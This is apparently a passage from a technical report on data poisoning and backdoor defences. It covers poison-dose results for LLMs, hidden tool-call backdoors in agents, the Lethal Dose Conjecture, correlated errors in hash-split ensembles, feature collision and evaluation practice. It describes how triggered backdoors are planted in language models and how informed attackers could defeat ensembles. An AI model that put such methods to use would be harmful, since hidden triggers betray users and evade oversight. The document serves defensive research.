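The largest test of how the dose depends on the amount of data comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, but some of the smaller models got half or double that. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each combination.

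Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured how much the output's perplexity, or unpredictability, rose after the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

No attack with 100 poisoned documents succeeded. With 250, the attack worked on models of every size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

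Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the extra clean text. A defender who splits a dataset needs to know how the required dose changes when only the amount of data changes. The smaller models were trained on between half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack was about equally effective across that range. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned samples still largely determined the attack's success when they increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000.

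*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden calls to software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and became common from about 1,000. To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker also needed at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones. If this carried over to an ensemble, a part with only a few hundred benign examples might be too small for a hidden backdoor of this kind.

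Souly and colleagues found that an attacker can poison a huge dataset with as few documents as a small one. They present this as bad news, but a constant dose would help a defender who splits the data among several models. If each of 21 models needed its own 250 poisoned documents, an attacker who could choose which models received them would need 2,750 to corrupt a majority of 11. However, they tested only a few simple backdoors, and on single models rather than ensembles. The dose they measured is also only an upper limit, since a better designed attack might need fewer documents.

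### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. Suppose the training set has S samples, and even the best learning method needs s clean samples to classify a given input accurately. The conjecture is that no defence can then tolerate more than about S/s poisoned samples.

In the formal version, s is the smallest number of clean samples from which some learning method gives the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The claim is that, for every learning method, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make that label no more likely to be predicted than by random guessing. The attacker would need, on average, at most a constant multiple of S/s insertions and deletions. The limit differs between inputs, so a handwritten "1", which is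 easy to learn, should be harder to attack than an "8".

Intuitively, if S/s of the S samples are poisoned, a random selection of s samples contains one poisoned sample on average. A method that needs s samples is then no longer assured of clean data.

For the Android data, suppose that no method can classify a certain app reliably with fewer than 553 samples. The limit is then of the order of 11,607/553, or 21 poisoned samples. A hash split into 21 parts survives up to ten, about half that limit. Wang and colleagues argue that hash splits are close to optimal because, if the conjecture is true, no other defence can beat them by more than a constant factor. The argument assumes that the base models learn from as few samples as any method could, and nobody knows how far today's models are from that.

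Wang and colleagues analyse three simplified tasks:

- In the easiest, the inputs form k groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k samples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning about a 1/k share of the data.
- In the hardest, there are m different inputs whose labels have nothing to do with each other, so the learner has to memorise them. The two quantities are of the order of m and 1/m.
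- In the last, each of k classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. Learning takes at least on the order of k/Δ samples, and poisoning a share of about Δ/k is enough. Δ is small when the input lies almost equally close to the centres of two clouds.

These proofs cover only learning methods that Wang and colleagues consider plausible, which excludes, for example, a method that ignores the training data and always gives the same answer. For the clouds, Wang and colleagues show that learning takes at least k/Δ samples, but not that this number is enough. If learning takes many more, S/s is smaller than the amount of poison in their attack, and the conjecture doesn't follow. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) describes the conjecture as rigorously proven only for the first two tasks.

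### A problem with noisy labels

A small calculation suggests that the formal version is wrong for noisy labels. Suppose the malware company has 10,000 files with identical features, of which 60% are malicious, and that the detector should call such files malicious. The majority of about 40 randomly chosen labels is "malicious" 90% of the time, so S/s is 250. But if the detector uses all 10,000 labels, the vote is 6,000 to 4,000, and an attacker has to insert about 2,000 "benign" labels to erase the lead.

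If only 51% of the files are malicious, the detector needs about 4,100 labels to be right 90% of the time. With a million files, S/s is about 240, but malicious files lead by 20,000. The attacker therefore needs about 80 times S/s, compared with eight times in the other case. This multiple keeps growing as the labels get closer to an even split, so no constant factor covers every case.

The same example shows that many poor base models can withstand more poisoning than fewer accurate ones. If the company divides the 10,000 labels into 250 parts of 40, about 225 models vote "malicious" and 25 "benign", and the vote survives 100 insertions. If it gives each of 10,000 models a single label, the vote is 6,000 to 4,000 and survives about 1,000 insertions. Levine and Feizi used one label per model on the MNIST ones and sevens. This works only if a model can learn something useful from one label,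 which is seldom the case.

### Later proofs

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a general proof. It covers an attacker who knows the target and can replace a share η of the training samples. The learner looks for a rule within some class, such as all rules that call a file malicious above a certain size. The VC dimension d measures the complexity of the class. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in the class can assign every possible combination of labels, and it is 1 for the file-size rules.

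Hanneke and colleagues prove that if some rule in the class is always right, the best achievable error under attack is on the order of d × η. Without an attack, a learner with n samples can achieve an error on the order of d/n. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore does about as much damage as reducing the training set to 100 clean samples. The conjecture describes the same relation, but their proof is for the error averaged over all inputs, and for data that are especially hard to learn. The relation need not hold for each input separately.

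*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extended this to cases where no rule is always right, for example because the labels are noisy. The attack then adds an error of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding figure for n clean samples is √(d/n), so a poisoned share of 1% again does about as much damage as having only 100 samples. But that damage can be much larger with noisy labels, of order 10% if d is 1, compared with 1% without noise.

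To keep the damage this small, the learner has to use randomness. Suppose about half of all files of a certain kind are malicious. A deterministic detector must switch from "benign" to "malicious" at some exact mix of labels, and an attacker who knows the label of the next file can push the data to the wrong side of that point. A randomised detector can gradually change its probability of answering "malicious" as the mix changes. Hash-based ensembles are exposed to this attack because their proof requires them to be deterministic. Their votes on such files would often be close, so their certificates would be small.

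The conjecture sets a limit for one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that it can therefore overstate the threat from an attacker who wants to cause errors in general.

### Base models that need less data

If S/s is roughly the limit, a defender can raise it by finding base models that learn from fewer samples. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. With augmentation, base models reached the same accuracy using half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on the traffic signs.

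Wang and colleagues used this to train more base models without making each one less accurate. At similar certified accuracy, the ensemble could then tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs.

They used ready-made sets of alterations. One of the two sets used for CIFAR-10 had been designed for that dataset, which could undermine the guarantee if the designers had used poisoned images. The other had been designed for ImageNet and worked about as well. Similarly, the malware company could try having its analysts design features that make malware easier to recognise from a few examples, as long as they use only files they trust.

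## When different base models fail together, and how to test for it

The dose calculations assume that an attacker has to change the base models' votes one at a time. If a single cause misleads all the models, 500 of them offer little more protection than five. The usual advice is to make the models diverse, but "diversity" can mean at least four things, and only one of them limits how many votes a poisoned sample can change.

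### Four meanings of diversity

Suppose the malware company trains 21 neural networks on its whole collection, each with its own random seed. The networks start from different random weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes, but all 21 train on every poisoned file. The trees in a random forest also differ in their training data, because the random draws leave any given file out of about 37% of them. That is too few to stop one mislabelled copy of a target from winning the vote.

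The company could also vary the architecture by training a forest, a linear classifier and a neural network on the same files. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) presents theory and experiments in favour of mixing different kinds of neural network. Mixing makes sense for mistakes that come from the weaknesses of one kind of model, but a poisoned sample can mislead all the models trained on it, whatever their architecture.

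The white square that Khan and Abusaqer added to their training images made different models fail together. They trained a forest and two linear classifiers on the same poisoned data. They didn't let the three vote, but the attack's success rate against each model is enough to estimate how often a vote would have failed. On the handwritten digits, the square fooled the forest every time, so a majority vote could have resisted only when both linear models did. The linear support vector machine resisted on just 0.4% of images, so the vote would have failed on at least 99.6%. For the pictures of clothes, the same reasoning gives at least 98.5%.

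Using different architectures is more helpful against poison designed for one particular network, though attackers can design poison that works on several. Goldblum and colleagues report that the MetaPoison attack succeeded against Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for its customers. The attackers had no inside knowledge of the models it would train.

A third meaning is disagreement on clean data, which is easy to measure because it needs only a test set. However, with two classes, two models can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so disagreement makes the vote closer and the certificate smaller. Disagreement on clean files is also weak evidence of how the models will vote on files with a trigger, where they may all give the attacker's answer.

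Finally, models can have separate training data, as in a hash split. 20 of the 21 models are then not trained on a given poisoned file, so they vote as they would have without it. This argument doesn't apply to seeds, architectures or disagreement, because each model may have trained on the poisoned file and learned the same thing from it.

Gosch and colleagues generalise this by counting how many parts one poisoned object can affect. In a hash split, the number is one. If it were two, a unanimous vote of 21 models would survive five poisoned objects instead of ten. If it were 11 or more, the vote would have no guarantee.

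Training each model on a separate part of the data limits the effect of any one sample, but it does not make the models' errors independent. The parts are selected at random from the same collection, so if an attacker has submitted many poisoned files of one kind, every part will contain some.

### What correlated errors do to the vote

Let q be the share of test files that a base model gets wrong, and c the correlation between the errors of two base models. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models always fail on the same files. For simplicity, we assume that q is the same for all N models and c the same for all pairs. For a randomly chosen test file, the share of models that get it wrong is q on average, and its variance is

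q(1 − q)(c + (1 − c)/N).

To see why, count each model as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each model's count has a variance of q(1 − q), and each pair of models has a covariance of c × q(1 − q). The variance of the total is the sum of N variance terms and N(N − 1) covariance terms. Dividing the total by N gives the share of models that are wrong, so dividing the variance by N² gives the formula.

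Suppose each of 21 models is wrong on 30% of files. If their errors are uncorrelated, the share of wrong votes has a variance of 0.21/21 = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.3, the variance is 0.21 × (0.3 + 0.7/21) = 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.26. The majority is wrong when the share of wrong votes exceeds 0.5. That threshold is two standard deviations above the average when errors are uncorrelated, but less than one when the correlation is 0.3.

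| Correlation | Standard deviation, 21 models | 201 models | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Adding voters reduces only the term (1 − c)/N. The rest of the variance, q(1 − q)c, stays the same however many voters there are. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 21 models to 201 makes almost no difference.

If the 21 models err independently, the majority is wrong on 2.6% of files. If their errors are correlated, the rate depends on how the failures cluster, not just on the standard deviation. In the beta-binomial model, a common choice for correlated votes, a correlation of 0.3 makes the majority wrong on about 24% of files. Adding models without limit would lower this only to about 23%, not much better than the 30% of a single model.

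The formula also helps to interpret disagreement. With two classes, two models disagree on a fraction 2q(1 − q)(1 − c) of files. Models that are wrong 30% of the time disagree on 42% of files if their errors are uncorrelated, and on 29% if the correlation is 0.3. Models that are wrong 10% of the time disagree on 18% of files even if their errors are uncorrelated. High disagreement can therefore come from inaccurate models as well as from a low correlation, so on its own it is a poor measure of protection.

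The concentrated label flips in Bena and colleagues' experiments probably increased both the error and the correlation, because most models then failed on the same files.

### A trigger in every part

A backdoor can mislead every model trained on a hash-split dataset, because hashing spreads the poisoned samples as evenly as the clean ones. Khan and Abusaqer's smallest attack altered 400 of 8,000 images. If those 8,000 were split into 21 parts, each part would hold about 381 images, and 19 of them, give or take four, would have the white square, which is still 5%.

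The certificate remains valid in this case, but it covers at most five altered images, so it is far too small to help.

Whether the attack would succeed depends on how many poisoned images each part contains. The 19 images come from nine different digits, so each part has only about two poisoned images of each. Testing the square is useful while several poisoned images are still in the same group. Once a group contains only one of them, many other pixels separate it from the clean images equally well, and the tree may never test the square. The backdoor could therefore be weaker in forests trained on such small parts. Khan and Abusaqer did not test this, but the experiment would be easy to run.

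Clean samples in each part can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples and found that some did not learn the backdoor. When they mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones that had the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. They observed this in language models and an image classifier.

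Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model, and the white square can illustrate it. A model trained only on images with the square, all labelled "0", need not learn to link the label to the square, because it can fit the data just as well by labelling every image "0". Adding clean sevens and eights to the training data rules this out, and the square becomes the obvious feature that distinguishes the zeros from the rest.

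Each part of a hash split normally contains mostly clean samples of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and those are the conditions that made the backdoor reliable. A company that tests its ensemble for backdoors should repeat the test as its collection grows, because more clean files could turn an ambiguous set of poisoned files into a working backdoor. Clarke and colleagues add that people who examine training examples one by one can underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

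### Features and cleaning shared by all models

Suppose the malware company measures 5,000 features of each file and wants to keep the 50 that best separate malicious files from benign ones. If it chooses them once, using all its customers' files, all 21 forests depend on that choice.

An attacker could exploit this without using any wrong labels. High byte randomness is a useful sign of malware, but compressed archives of holiday photos have it too. If the attacker submits enough of these archives, labelled "benign", randomness will appear to be a poor sign of malware and may drop out of the top 50. None of the forests could then use it, and they might all miss a new encrypted virus.

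Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which researchers poisoned LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, three methods used for feature selection in malware detection. All three are linear models that penalise large weights. LASSO and the elastic net can reduce the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, so people use them to decide which features to keep.

The certificate does not hold when the models share a feature list in this way, unless the company chooses the features from trusted files. Alternatively, each model could choose its own features from its own part. This is safe even if every file comes from a customer, but 95 files are very few for choosing among 5,000 features. The company could also try to prove that a given number of poisoned files cannot change the shared list. The vote would then be safe against that number of poisoned files or the number its ordinary guarantee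 covers, whichever is smaller.

Cleaning the data can cause the same problem. If the company relabels files according to their nearest neighbours in the whole collection, a poisoned file can influence the labels of files in other parts. A poisoned file that is among the nearest neighbours of four other files can affect up to five parts, so a unanimous vote of 21 is guaranteed to withstand only two such files. When the data has many features, some files can be among the nearest neighbours of very many others, and the guarantee may disappear.

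Cleaning does not affect the guarantee if each part is cleaned separately, or if the decision to remove a file depends only on that file. For example, the company can safely drop all files larger than 50 megabytes, because a poisoned file cannot change whether this rule removes another file.

### A shared pretrained model

Many image and language models start from a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general dataset. The defender then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller dataset for the specific task. Random forests don't usually start this way, but the company could use features from a pretrained network as inputs to its forests.

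If all the base models start from the same pretrained model, an attacker can prepare poison that suits all of them. Goldblum and colleagues describe a type of attack called feature collision. The attacker chooses a target t, which the models should misclassify, and an ordinary sample b from the class they should assign to it. The attacker then looks for a poisoned sample x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

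where f(x) stands for the features that the pretrained network calculates from x. The first term makes the poison resemble the target in the eyes of the network. The second keeps it similar to b, so that a person would still give it b's label, and β sets the balance between the two. A model that learns from the poison is likely to give the target the same label. If every base model uses the same f, a sample that lies close to the target for one model lies close to it for all of them.

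The certificate holds under this attack if the pretrained network is fixed and trustworthy, because each poisoned sample is still in only one part of the training data. But the attack may need fewer poisoned samples, closer to the certified minimum, because the attacker doesn't have to adapt the poison to each model.

Using several different pretrained networks would make feature collision harder. Goldblum and colleagues report that it tends to fail if the attacker does not know the network's architecture and training settings. But most people start from a small set of standard networks, so an attacker can collect many of them and design poison that collides in all of them.

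The problem is worse if someone has poisoned the pretraining data. All 21 base models would then start with the same backdoor, which can persist even after fine-tuning on clean data. The certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data. A malicious file with the trigger might get all 21 votes for "benign", and the certificate would then guarantee, as strongly as it can, that poisoning a few of the company's own files could not change this wrong answer.

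### The few experiments on backdoors and informed attackers

Researchers have run few experiments on how ensembles with split training data withstand backdoors, and no published test appears to use a hash-based ensemble of random forests. The clearest results are Wang and Feizi's for neural networks on ImageNet, where an ensemble with 16 parts resisted small backdoor attacks but failed against large ones.

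In *BDEL*, Xing, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained a different type of neural network on each of several random subsets of the training data. They also used self-ensembling, in which a network typically learns partly from an average of its own earlier versions or predictions. The method needs no separate set of clean data. They reported that it was effective against several types of backdoor and did better than existing defences.

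That result is encouraging, but it does not show that different architectures protect against backdoors, because the method also changes the data and the training procedure. One would have to remove each change in turn to see which one matters. Bena and colleagues class the method among the defences that rely on experiments rather than proofs.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, a more recent paper, compares a single fine-tuned language model with an ensemble of 20, each fine-tuned on a separate part of the data. The attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data (answers that people have compared with each other) to insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, into the model's output. The table shows the attack's success for OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A higher temperature makes the choice of each word more random.

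| Subject | Temperature | Single model | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.25 | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Immigration | 0.8 | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Tesla | 0.8 | 48.9% | 5.7% |

The ensemble did far better than its certificate could promise, even though about 10% of each part would still have been poisoned.

Two things may explain the improvement. Each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned samples, which may have been too few to teach it the behaviour reliably. The models also voted on every token, so "Tesla" gets into an answer only if it wins the vote at a particular position. If each model tends to mention the company at a different point, the word may never win, even though every model has learned to use it.

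An attacker who knew about the vote could try to make the models agree, for example by always putting the subject in the same opening sentence. The experiment used an existing attack that does not seem to have been adapted to the ensemble. The 20 models also presumably started from the same pretrained model, so the result does not cover poison in the pretraining data.

*DOBEL* (2025) presents what it calls the first method designed to detect backdoors in ensembles. The method builds test ensembles and examines the size of the models' internal feature vectors. It identified backdoored ensembles with 98.9% accuracy. Such a detector could be useful to someone who receives a finished ensemble, but its accuracy doesn't show whether splitting the data would have kept the backdoor out. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) is about combining parts of several models into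 one, and describes the case where some of the models share a backdoor as underexplored.

Attackers who know the defence are even rarer in these experiments. Bena and colleagues compared 12 methods that make models harder to poison. Four of these, including their own, are ensembles without a certificate. For three of them, the attacker knew no more than the data, and for the fourth, by Xing and colleagues, the attacker's knowledge was unspecified. This gap matters less for certified ensembles, because their proofs cover attackers with any amount of knowledge.

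### Tests for a claim of robustness

A convincing test needs an attacker who knows the defence, including the hash function, the number of models and their settings. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, criticises evaluations that leave out attackers who adapt. Bena and colleagues justify their simpler attacker by noting that most cyberattacks are unsophisticated but still do damage. That is a good reason to test simple attacks as well, but a defence tested only against simple attacks should not be called robust against attackers who study it.

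For a hash-based ensemble of forests, an informed attack would not be hard to build. The attacker can alter unused bytes so that mislabelled copies of a target land in different parts of the training data. For general damage, the attacker can use Timber, and the search takes less computation when the data is split because a flipped label affects only one forest. With 21 forests of 100 trees, the attacker has to regrow parts of at most 100 trees for each candidate flip, instead of 2,100. Researchers could report the smallest successful attack alongside the certificate.

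The results should include accuracy with and without poison, not only the drop between them, because a model whose accuracy doesn't drop may have been less accurate from the start. With only 725 test emails from Spambase, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two models can easily be due to chance. Repeating the experiment with different training and test splits would show how much the results vary.

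Accuracy can also hide the failure the attacker wants, so the malware company needs to measure recall on malware and the share of benign files that raise a false alarm. To test for a backdoor, it also needs to add the trigger to malicious files that the ensemble detects without it, and count how many now pass. It should run the same test on an ensemble trained without the poison, because some triggers might make even a clean model classify malware as benign.

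The test also needs a single forest as a baseline, with its leaf size and bootstrap size tuned as carefully as the ensemble's settings. The experiments with small ensembles lacked this comparison. The single forest may do surprisingly well, as single neural networks did in some of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' experiments.

The attacker and defender should both fix their settings before the final attack. In Bena and colleagues' experiments at larger poisoning budgets, their best method gained most with nine trees against one attack and with 15 against the other. If researchers choose the number of trees after seeing the results, they give the ensemble an advantage that no real defender would have.

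Error correlation has to be measured on models trained on poisoned data, and on the inputs the attacker cares about. Suppose 21 models learn a backdoor but otherwise make independent errors on 5% of files. On clean test files, their error correlation is 0, and the ensemble looks ideal. If a tenth of the test files carry the trigger, all the models fail on those files, and the correlation over the whole test set rises to 0.66.

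Every model is always wrong on the triggered files, so their errors don't vary and a correlation can't be calculated from those files alone. The company should look at both the error rate and the correlation, separately for clean and triggered files. Recording how many models fail on each triggered file is also useful. If 11 of 21 votes are wrong, correcting one model would reverse the answer, but if all 21 are wrong, the company would have to correct 11.
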